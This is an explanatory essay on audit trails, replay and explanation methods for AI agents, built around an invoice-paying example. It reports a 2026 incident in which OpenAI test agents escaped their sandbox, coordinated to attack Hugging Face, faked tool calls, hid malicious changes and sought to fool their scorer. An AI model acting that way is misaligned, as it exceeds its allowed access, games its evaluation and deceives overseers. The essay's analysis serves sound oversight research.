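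Much of the relevant information also lies outside the company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance", according to which accountability requires tracing data across organisational as well as technical boundaries. The invoice comes from a supplier, the agent from a vendor, and the model perhaps from a third firm. Each firm can change something that affects payments, so the company's graph will have gaps unless these firms keep records that can be linked.

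Common standards would help with this, but most are still drafts. Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The IETF draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but it is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. NIST's draft templates for AI documentation cover datasets and models but not yet whole systems, so they have no field for an approval step or a payment limit. The drafts Zhao read describe what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

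### Hash chains

People relying on a trace also need to know whether anyone has edited it. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from content. Any change to the content almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find different content with the same fingerprint.

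In a chain, each record's hash covers the record itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i-1))

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. In a trace with three records, r_1 might be the order lookup, r_2 the agent's decision to pay 1,240 euros, and r_3 the bank's confirmation. The software computes h_1 from r_1 and h_0, then h_2 from r_2 and h_1, then h_3 from r_3 and h_2. Anyone can verify the chain by recomputing each hash from its record and the stored hash before it, then comparing the result with the stored value.

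Now someone changes the amount in record 2 to 1,420 euros:

| What the forger changes | Check on record 1 | Check on record 2 | Check on record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 only | passes | fails | passes |
| Record 2 and h_2 | passes | passes | fails |
| Record 2, h_2 and h_3 | passes | passes | passes |

In the first row, the hash of the altered record no longer matches h_2. If the forger replaces h_2 with the correct hash, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the old h_3 depended on the old h_2. The forger can keep replacing hashes until the last record, and then every check passes. The chain exposes careless edits and edits by people who can change only part of the file, but not edits by someone who can rewrite all of it, since computing hashes requires no secret. With digital signatures the forger would also need the signing key, but the operator normally has that.

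A forger can also simply delete record 3, leaving a chain of two records that still verifies. Or the software may never write a record, so the hashes have nothing to protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system of this type, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them will.

Operators can also delete sensitive content without breaking a hash chain. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hashes cover a digest of each record's sensitive content, so the chain still verifies after the operator makes that content unrecoverable. This suits a company that must delete personal data, but it limits what a later investigation can learn. If only the digest of an invoice survives, an investigator can confirm that a copy matches the original, but she can't recover the invoice if nobody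 has a copy.

### What an outside witness adds

A rewritten chain can be detected if someone the operator doesn't control keeps a little information about the original. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that chains an agent's records in this way, and a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. The witness for the invoice agent never has to see an invoice. At six in the evening, it might store the number 3 and the hash h_3. If the company later produces a chain of two records, the count is too low. If it produces a rebuilt chain of three, the last hash is wrong. If it produces a chain of five, the witness checks that the third hash is still h_3.

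Records are protected only once the witness has received a hash of them. If the agent pays 400 invoices a day and the witness stores a hash each midnight, someone can rewrite nearly a full day's records before the next hash is stored. With hourly hashes, and payments spread evenly over the day, they could rewrite only about 17 payments. The witness also has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may provide evidence of tampering but doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

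Even a fully independent witness cannot detect events that never entered the log, or entries that were false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making aider's software write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified every time. An outside witness would have stored the latest hash of each false log and confirmed it later.

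### Who writes the record

So it matters who writes the record as well as who guards it. If the agent keeps its own log, for example by calling a "write to log" tool, the model has to decide to make each entry, and it can forget one or get it wrong. It is better to have the harness record each tool call automatically. The harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, so it can record a call whether or not the model mentions it.

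But the harness can leave things out too. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. An invoice agent with the same defect might propose three payments at once, have them rejected, and then propose only one of them. The log would show that one payment, and nobody reading it would learn that the agent had also proposed the other two.

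Such gaps were fairly rare. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. But readers can't tell which ones they are. When Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records, the best of three AI examiners identified 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent of the altered copies but also flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37 per cent of the altered copies.

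A second record solves much of this problem if something other than the harness writes it. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model and another where the harness starts programs and changes files. They compared these logs with the harness's record. Items found only in the outside logs were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were fabrications or rewrites. With rules fixed before the runs began, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

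The team needed both loggers. In a further test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic contained the same false pass as the harness's record. The other logger had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had one. The experiments covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for days. They also assume that whoever runs the loggers is honest. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the team examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

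The bank already keeps a second record of the invoice agent's payments, so the company can match bank payments against traces every night. A bank payment with no matching trace means the log has a gap or someone else used the account. A trace with no matching bank payment means the payment failed or never happened. For this to work, the agent needs its own bank login. In another of Zhao's cases, a mail server shows four emails and the agent's log shows only three, but nobody can tell who sent the fourth because the account is shared.

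The bank's record doesn't show which order the agent consulted, and it contains nothing about the invoices the agent held. To find an invoice that the agent wrongly held and failed to log, the company needs a list of incoming invoices from its mail system.

How complete the records must be depends on what the company wants to show. Suppose it claims that a person approved every payment above 5,000 euros last month. If the approval log is complete, one 8,000-euro bank payment with no approval in the log refutes the claim. To support the claim, the company has to show that it has found every payment above the limit and has an approval for each. Zhao proves, for a simple model in which the operator may omit actions from its own log, that no sound rule can confirm such a claim from that log alone, however well signatures and hash chains protect it. If the company has lost an hour of the approval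 log, it can't tell from the log whether a payment from that hour was approved, because the approval may have been given and its record lost.

### Replaying a run

Even with a complete trace, engineers often can't reproduce an agent's decision by running it again, partly because language models choose their words by random sampling. Setting the randomness, or "temperature", to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and small rounding differences that depend on batch size can change the output. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

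Others are more optimistic about hosted models. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 98 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) matched when output was regenerated with the same settings. Engineers can therefore notice when a vendor has swapped the model, since different models' outputs differ far more. The result is less reassuring for a single payment, where one different token can change "pay" to "hold". If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, engineers can only test how its successor handles the invoice.

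The world outside the agent also changes. By Friday, someone may have corrected order 883, and the bank balance will be different. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which engineers freeze the tools' responses. The frozen responses work only while the agent makes the same calls. If it looks up order 884 this time, there is no stored response, and the engineers need a rule for what happens next.

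Replaying an agent's recorded code can give different results even when no language model is called. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of this 26-run difference came from printed output, and it shrank to four runs when they compared only database changes and test results. In one case, the same call returned the same response but changed the database differently. For the invoice agent, this is a reason to record the final state as well as the bank's reply.

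Engineers can replay a model's stored answers instead of querying it again. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record a run at the points where its outcome could vary, then serve some of the answers from the record and run the rest with new code. If the invoice agent paid a bill twice, its developers could replay the model's original decision and check whether a new duplicate filter blocks the second payment. A successful test would show that the filter would have stopped that payment, but not what the model would decide if it saw the bill again. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time, although the model calls were simulated.

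## Reconstructing a failure from the record

The trace of a failed run may contain dozens of steps, most of them harmless. To learn from the failure, an investigator has to find the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and treats the earliest decisive error as the cause.

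In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ_t be the run we would get by replacing the action at step t with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps as they were and letting the later steps follow from the change. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0

and the cause is the decisive mistake with the smallest t. If several agents work together, the one that acted at that step is responsible.

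Suppose a supplier sends invoice 5120 for 2,400 euros, and the matching order, number 917, is also for 2,400. The invoice agent should pay, but it holds the invoice, and the supplier complains a month later. The run had six steps:

| Step | What the agent did | Result of correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the amount and order number correctly but copied the date wrongly | Agent still holds the invoice |
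| 2 | Opened order 971, for 1,900 euros, instead of order 917 | Agent pays |
| 3 | Compared 2,400 with 1,900 and found a gap of 500 | No mistake to correct |
| 4 | Found the supplier on the approved list | No mistake to correct |
| 5 | Skipped the second look at the order number that the rules require for large gaps | Agent pays |
| 6 | Held the invoice because of the gap | No mistake to correct |

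The errors at steps 2 and 5 are both decisive, and by convention the earliest decisive error is the cause, so the cause is step 2. The company might gain more from fixing step 5, because a working second check would catch a wrong order number regardless of how the error arose.

Now suppose that at step 4 the agent also searched for the supplier under its old name, didn't find it, and treated it as unapproved, which gave it a second reason to hold the invoice. If we correct only step 2, the amounts match, but the agent still holds the invoice because the supplier seems unapproved. If we correct only step 4, it still holds the invoice because the amounts differ. No single correction prevents the failure, so under the definition the failure has no cause, even though the agent made two errors that were each enough to produce it. The investigator would do better to report the smallest set of corrections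 that works, here steps 2 and 4 together.

This result depends on how the investigator changes later steps after correcting an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues have them "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that allowed the investigator to repair every later mistake, correcting step 2 would make the second run succeed after all, but so would correcting the date at step 1. The cause of any failure would then be its first mistake, however trivial. It makes more sense to change later steps only where they depend on the corrected one.

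A trace also doesn't show what would have happened with the right order at step 2. An investigator can work this out if the agent follows simple written rules. If the agent is a language model, engineers would have to replay the run from step 2 with the right order, preferably many times. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 replays, step 2 is very probably decisive.

### Locating errors in test data

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to measure how well language models can find decisive errors. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate, for instance to answer questions that require web searches. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and settled those by discussion, so the reference answers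 are expert judgements.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once, and found the right step in 14.2 per cent when it went through the log step by step. Random guessing would have found the agent in about 21 per cent of cases and the step in about 12 per cent. Reading the whole log helps the model find the agent because it can compare what all the agents did, but models struggle to find one detail in a long text. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

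Finding the approximate location of an error is easier. On logs from the one system that engineers had designed by hand, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43 per cent of the time. When its results were added up over all that system's failures, each method also correctly identified the agent that caused the most. A company might therefore learn which agent causes the most failures but not why invoice 5120 was held.

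In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find and classify every error in a trace. The 148 traces came from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Annotators marked 841 errors across the traces' 1,987 spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call. The strictest score counts an error only if the model gets both its type and its location right. On this score, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 18.3 per cent on the research traces and 5.0 per cent on the software traces. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process. The average trace contained between five and six errors, and the annotations don't single out the decisive one, so an investigator would still have to find it even if a model scored perfectly.

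Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, though long traces probably remain harder than short ones. *TraceSIR* (2026) tries to handle long traces by dividing the work among three AI agents. One condenses each trace, another diagnoses the problems, and a third writes a report on several runs together. The system produced good reports on its own benchmark, but their quality may depend on the underlying model, and its reporting method assumes a moderate number of runs.

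### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators faced a much larger record in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Identifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face took records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. From its log, Hugging Face could work out what the attacker had done, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that it discovered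 suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI also let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

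The records established the order of the main events and showed that the agents had cooperated. Nearly all the agents ran on two models, about 95 per cent on an unreleased research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. To test the transcripts' completeness, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched them for the actions that had written those messages. They concluded that they had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity. Because those transcripts had gaps, they covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

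The records left more room for disagreement about the agents' motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who saw only the attack would naturally suspect the agents of trying to steal the answers, and would need to read their reasoning to learn that many of them didn't need those answers.

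Wijk and colleagues' interpretation is better supported, since they could read reasoning and messages that Hugging Face couldn't. It still assumes that the written reasoning reflects what drove the agents, and a single motive may not explain the behavior of 700 agents. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to those running the test.

The agents' attitude is similarly hard to judge from their actions alone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Both can be true, because an agent can avoid doing damage while knowing that it shouldn't be there.

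Most transcripts were missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because resets of the agents' environments wiped recent entries. About 7 per cent contained tool calls that agents had faked while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

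The definition of a decisive error works less well here than for an invoice, because there are several possible first causes. OpenAI traces the agents' use of improvised message boards to training runs in May, in which some tasks were impossible because the agents couldn't reach the files they needed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Staff linked it to agents using such a board during a test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI then paused its cyber tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the relevant events began.

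A different choice at any of these points might have prevented the break-in. Under the earliest-error rule, the cause would be something in May, but nobody can rerun two months of training and testing with one change. Outside researchers couldn't even question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Listing the points where someone could realistically have acted is probably more useful. The alert of 27 June belongs on that list, and it came from a record that people had read without seeing its significance.

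Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The cost of reading

Reading Hugging Face's 17,600 actions at one a minute would take one person about 293 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. That pace is probably too fast for careful reading. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, or between two and three minutes per span. At that rate, the same person would need roughly 650 to 870 hours.

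The transcripts at OpenAI were far longer, many of them several million tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and someone reads 250 words a minute, one million tokens take 50 hours to read. The three researchers had six days, but reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Routine work also produces a lot to read. An agent that processes 400 invoices a day, each in a six-step run, records 2,400 steps. At one minute per step, reading them all would take 40 hours, or a full day's work for five clerks. If 2 per cent of the runs go wrong, reading only those would take 48 minutes. But the clerks would first have to know which runs went wrong, and a trace may look normal even when the agent has paid for goods that never arrived.

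### AI readers of traces

Hugging Face and Wijk and colleagues both had AI agents do most of the reading. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues also ran into safeguards until OpenAI gave them access without those restrictions. A company that plans to read its traces with AI should find out before an incident whether its chosen model will process them.

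Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. They say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time without AI, but that their AI readers were often unreliable. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three researchers could only spot-check. One reader missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

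The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one episode, an agent gave a malicious change an innocent-looking description, and the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader reviewed the episode and suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. A person who saw only such summaries would think better of the agents than the record justifies.

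Even simple counts depended on the reader. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent. A search for faked tool calls found them in 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the researchers knew about from other sources, so the count is best read as a minimum.

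More worryingly, the model analyzing the record might deceive the investigators. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one. A second analysis by another developer's model would be useful, though both models could still miss the same things.

The invoice company can measure a reader's reliability before depending on it. Suppose clerks prepare 100 traces with known errors and 100 without, and the reader flags 80 of the faulty traces and 5 of the sound ones. The company then gives it 10,000 new traces, of which 2 per cent are faulty:

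| Traces | Number | Reader flags | Reader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Sound | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

Only about one flagged trace in four is faulty, but at six minutes per trace, the clerks can check all the flagged ones in 65 hours, while reading every trace would take 1,000. The 40 faulty traces that the reader passed are a bigger problem, because nobody checks them. Clerks should also read a random sample of the passed traces, since real errors may be harder to spot than the ones the clerks chose for the test.

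Requiring the reader of the record to name the step behind each finding can make checking faster. If the reader reports that the agent opened the wrong order at step 2, a clerk can compare the order numbers in a minute without rereading the whole run.

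## Explanations computed from the model

A clerk who compares the order numbers for invoice 5120 can see that the agent opened order 971 instead of 917, but not why. The language model may have swapped two digits, the scan may have been blurred, or an old note in the agent's memory may have linked this supplier with order 971. A good trace contains both the scan and the note, but doesn't show which of them affected the agent's choice.

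An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces the people who read it. "The model swapped two digits" is plausible to anyone who has mistyped a phone number, but it is unfaithful if the agent would have opened the right order without the note. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. An accountant would find it absurd that an agent holds invoices because their logo is on the left of the page, but if that is the reason, the company needs to know it.

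*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) similarly distinguishes faithful explanations from justifications. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its logic resembles the algorithm's. A justification is an argument that a decision is correct, whether or not the argument reflects how the system reached that decision. A clerk can reasonably pay an invoice because of a good justification, whoever came up with it, but the justification is poor evidence that the agent will decide the next invoice well.

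In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view, an explanation always answers a why-question comparing two or more possibilities. "Why did the agent hold this invoice?" could mean why it held the invoice rather than paying it, or why it held this one and paid a similar one yesterday. Methods for explaining models make different comparisons, so an explanation can be faithful and still not help with the question someone is asking.

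### Feature attribution

Suppose the invoice agent gets a fraud score from a separate model and holds any invoice that scores 0.50 or more. The model checks for two warning signs, an unusually large amount and a new bank account. An invoice scores 0.10 with neither sign, 0.30 with only the large amount, 0.40 with only the new account, and 0.90 with both. The agent holds an invoice with both signs, and the manager wants to know how much each sign contributed to the score.

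The answer depends on which sign we add first. If we start with the large amount, it adds 0.20 and the new account then adds 0.60. If we start with the new account, it adds 0.30 and the large amount then adds 0.50. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains when several players cooperate, is the average over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

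Here N is the set of all n features, S is any set of features that doesn't include feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each order counts for half:

φ_amount = ½ (0.20 + 0.50) = 0.35

φ_account = ½ (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.80, which is the difference between a score of 0.90 and a score of 0.10. Now compare a second fraud model:

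| Warning signs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, pay | 0.10, pay |
| Large amount only | 0.30, pay | 0.45, pay |
| New account only | 0.40, pay | 0.55, hold |
| Both | 0.90, hold | 0.90, hold |
| Shapley value of the amount | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of the account | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the second model, the effects of the two signs add up. In the first, the signs together add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this extra equally between them. Raising both single-sign scores by the same amount never changes the Shapley values. A manager who knows only these values can't predict whether the agent will stop a small invoice from a supplier that has just changed banks, because one model would let it through and the other would stop it.

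Shapley values also depend on the baseline, the case we compare the invoice with. The baseline above was an invoice with no warning signs. If the company instead compares the invoice with an ordinary one from a new account, the first model's Shapley values become 0.50 for the amount and 0 for the account. Yet if the same invoice had named a known account, its score would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.30 and the agent would have paid it. So a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature makes no difference.

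*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

With 20 warning signs there are about a million combinations, so software such as SHAP, the most common tool for computing Shapley values, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. SHAP takes its baseline from the training data. Another common method, integrated gradients, adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained. For images, the baseline is often a black picture.

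### Tests with randomised models

For image classifiers, attribution methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classification. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map for a photo of a bird looked right if it highlighted the bird.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency map may not reflect what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. If a method gives the same map for a network that learned real diagnoses from CT scans and one that memorised random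 diagnoses, the map can't depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the randomisation test. Their maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. People could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which keeps the image visible in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost at once.

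An explanation that stays the same when someone destroys the model can't support what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust in that model.

Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, finds that randomising the weights produces quite different maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that depended on the weights in some meaningless way would also change. Passing the check shows only that the method depends on the model somehow, though failing it is a good reason to reject the method.

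### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what anyone could learn from attributions even if the software computed them perfectly. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

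A fraud model might have a single feature, the percentage gap between the invoice and the order. The baseline, with no gap, scores 0.10, and an invoice with a 2 per cent gap scores 0.50, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.40. The score might still be rising at 2 per cent and reach 0.60 at 3 per cent, or it might have peaked earlier and fall to 0.40 at 3 per cent. The attribution is the same in both cases, but a supplier who wants to know whether a smaller gap would have lowered the score needs to know which is true.

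The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, for instance that the score rises with the gap or that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution,

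specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model has both.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. My fraud model uses two yes-or-no signs, so it illustrates the problem but isn't an instance of the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

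Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can mislead outside this worst case, in models that nobody trained to defeat their own explanations. They prove that, for one very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

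So the objection has some force against the theorem and much less against the experiments. Even so, a company could find that attributions work well for its own fraud model. It would have to check by changing inputs and comparing the model's new scores with the scores expected from the attributions.

It might then prefer to skip the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the input. A small fraud model can complete that many runs in moments. An agent that needs two seconds per run would take about 11 hours.

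### Counterfactual explanations

Many questions need far fewer runs. A supplier whose invoice is on hold mostly wants to know what would have to be different for the agent to pay. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering with the smallest change that would alter the decision. They wrote with European data protection law in mind and discuss how such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

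If x is the actual invoice, the software looks for an altered invoice x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where d measures how far apart the two invoices are. Take the invoice with a large amount and a new account. In the first fraud model, a known account would lower the score to 0.30 and an ordinary amount would lower it to 0.40, so either change would lead the agent to pay. In the second, a known account would lower the score to 0.45, but an ordinary amount would leave it at 0.55, and the agent would still hold the invoice. The counterfactuals reveal the difference that the Shapley values hid.

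They also show why one decision often has several explanations. In the first model, both changes involve a single sign, so neither is smaller. With amounts and dates, which change is smallest depends on how we measure distance. No calculation can settle whether cutting an invoice by 500 euros is a smaller change than sending it ten days later, and a company could pick the measure that makes its decisions look best.

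The supplier can't change how old its bank account is, so the counterfactual "if you had used a known account" may be true but useless to it. "If the amount had been smaller" is more useful, but it could help a fraudster, who could split one large invoice into two. A counterfactual also changes one field and keeps the rest the same, which may be unrealistic. For example, an invoice for 4,000 euros instead of 12,000 would no longer match its order.

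A counterfactual is a claim about what the model does with a particular input, so anyone who can run the model can easily test the claim's faithfulness by entering that input. For an agent based on a language model, engineers should repeat the run several times. If the agent opens the wrong order for invoice 5120 in 18 of 20 runs with the old note in its memory, but in only one of 20 runs without it, the note very probably caused the error.

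But this doesn't show how the note changed the decision, or whether similar notes will mislead the agent about other suppliers. The smallest change that alters the decision may also have nothing to do with a sensible reason for it. If removing a comma from the supplier's address changes "hold" to "pay", that is a true counterfactual and a serious warning about the agent, but the supplier would learn little from it.

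### Models that people can read

With the threshold at 0.50, each fraud model amounts to one rule. The first model's rule is "Hold the invoice if the amount is large and the account is new", and the second's is "Hold the invoice if the account is new". Anyone who reads these rules can tell which invoices the company will hold, without Shapley values or counterfactuals.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. She points out that if a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, people could use the explanation as the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the people who rely on it usually don't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful fields such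 as amounts and dates.

A readable model is faithful by construction, provided it is the model that makes the decision, but whether people can read it needs testing. Rosenfeld and Richardson count decision trees as transparent, especially fairly small ones. A tree with 5,000 branches is also a list of rules, but no clerk could predict what it would do with the next invoice. One can test readability by giving clerks the model and some new invoices, and counting how often they predict its decisions correctly.

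Rudin's advice is much harder to follow for invoices in their original form. Suppliers send scans, photographs and emails in several languages, and nobody has written a short set of rules for reading them all. A language model can read them, but its decisions depend on billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

The company can still divide the work between a language model, which reads the amount, order number and bank account from each invoice, and a short set of rules, which decides whether to pay. If the trace contains the extracted fields and the rules, it fully explains how each decision followed from those fields. A clerk can compare the fields with the invoice, which is much easier than judging an explanation of a neural network. If the language model reads "1.250" as one and a quarter, the clerk will see the error, though not what caused it.

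This seems to me the best arrangement for routine payments, although the company would miss anything that an unreadable model could have detected but the rules don't cover. The company could let such a model hold invoices for a clerk to examine but never let it release a payment. Its unexplained decisions would then delay payments rather than lose money. The arrangement doesn't help with an agent that plans its own steps, negotiates by email or investigates why an order is missing, because nobody can reduce that work to a short list of rules.

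### Attribution graphs

For such agents, researchers try to find out what happens inside the language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing this. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular token in the answer.

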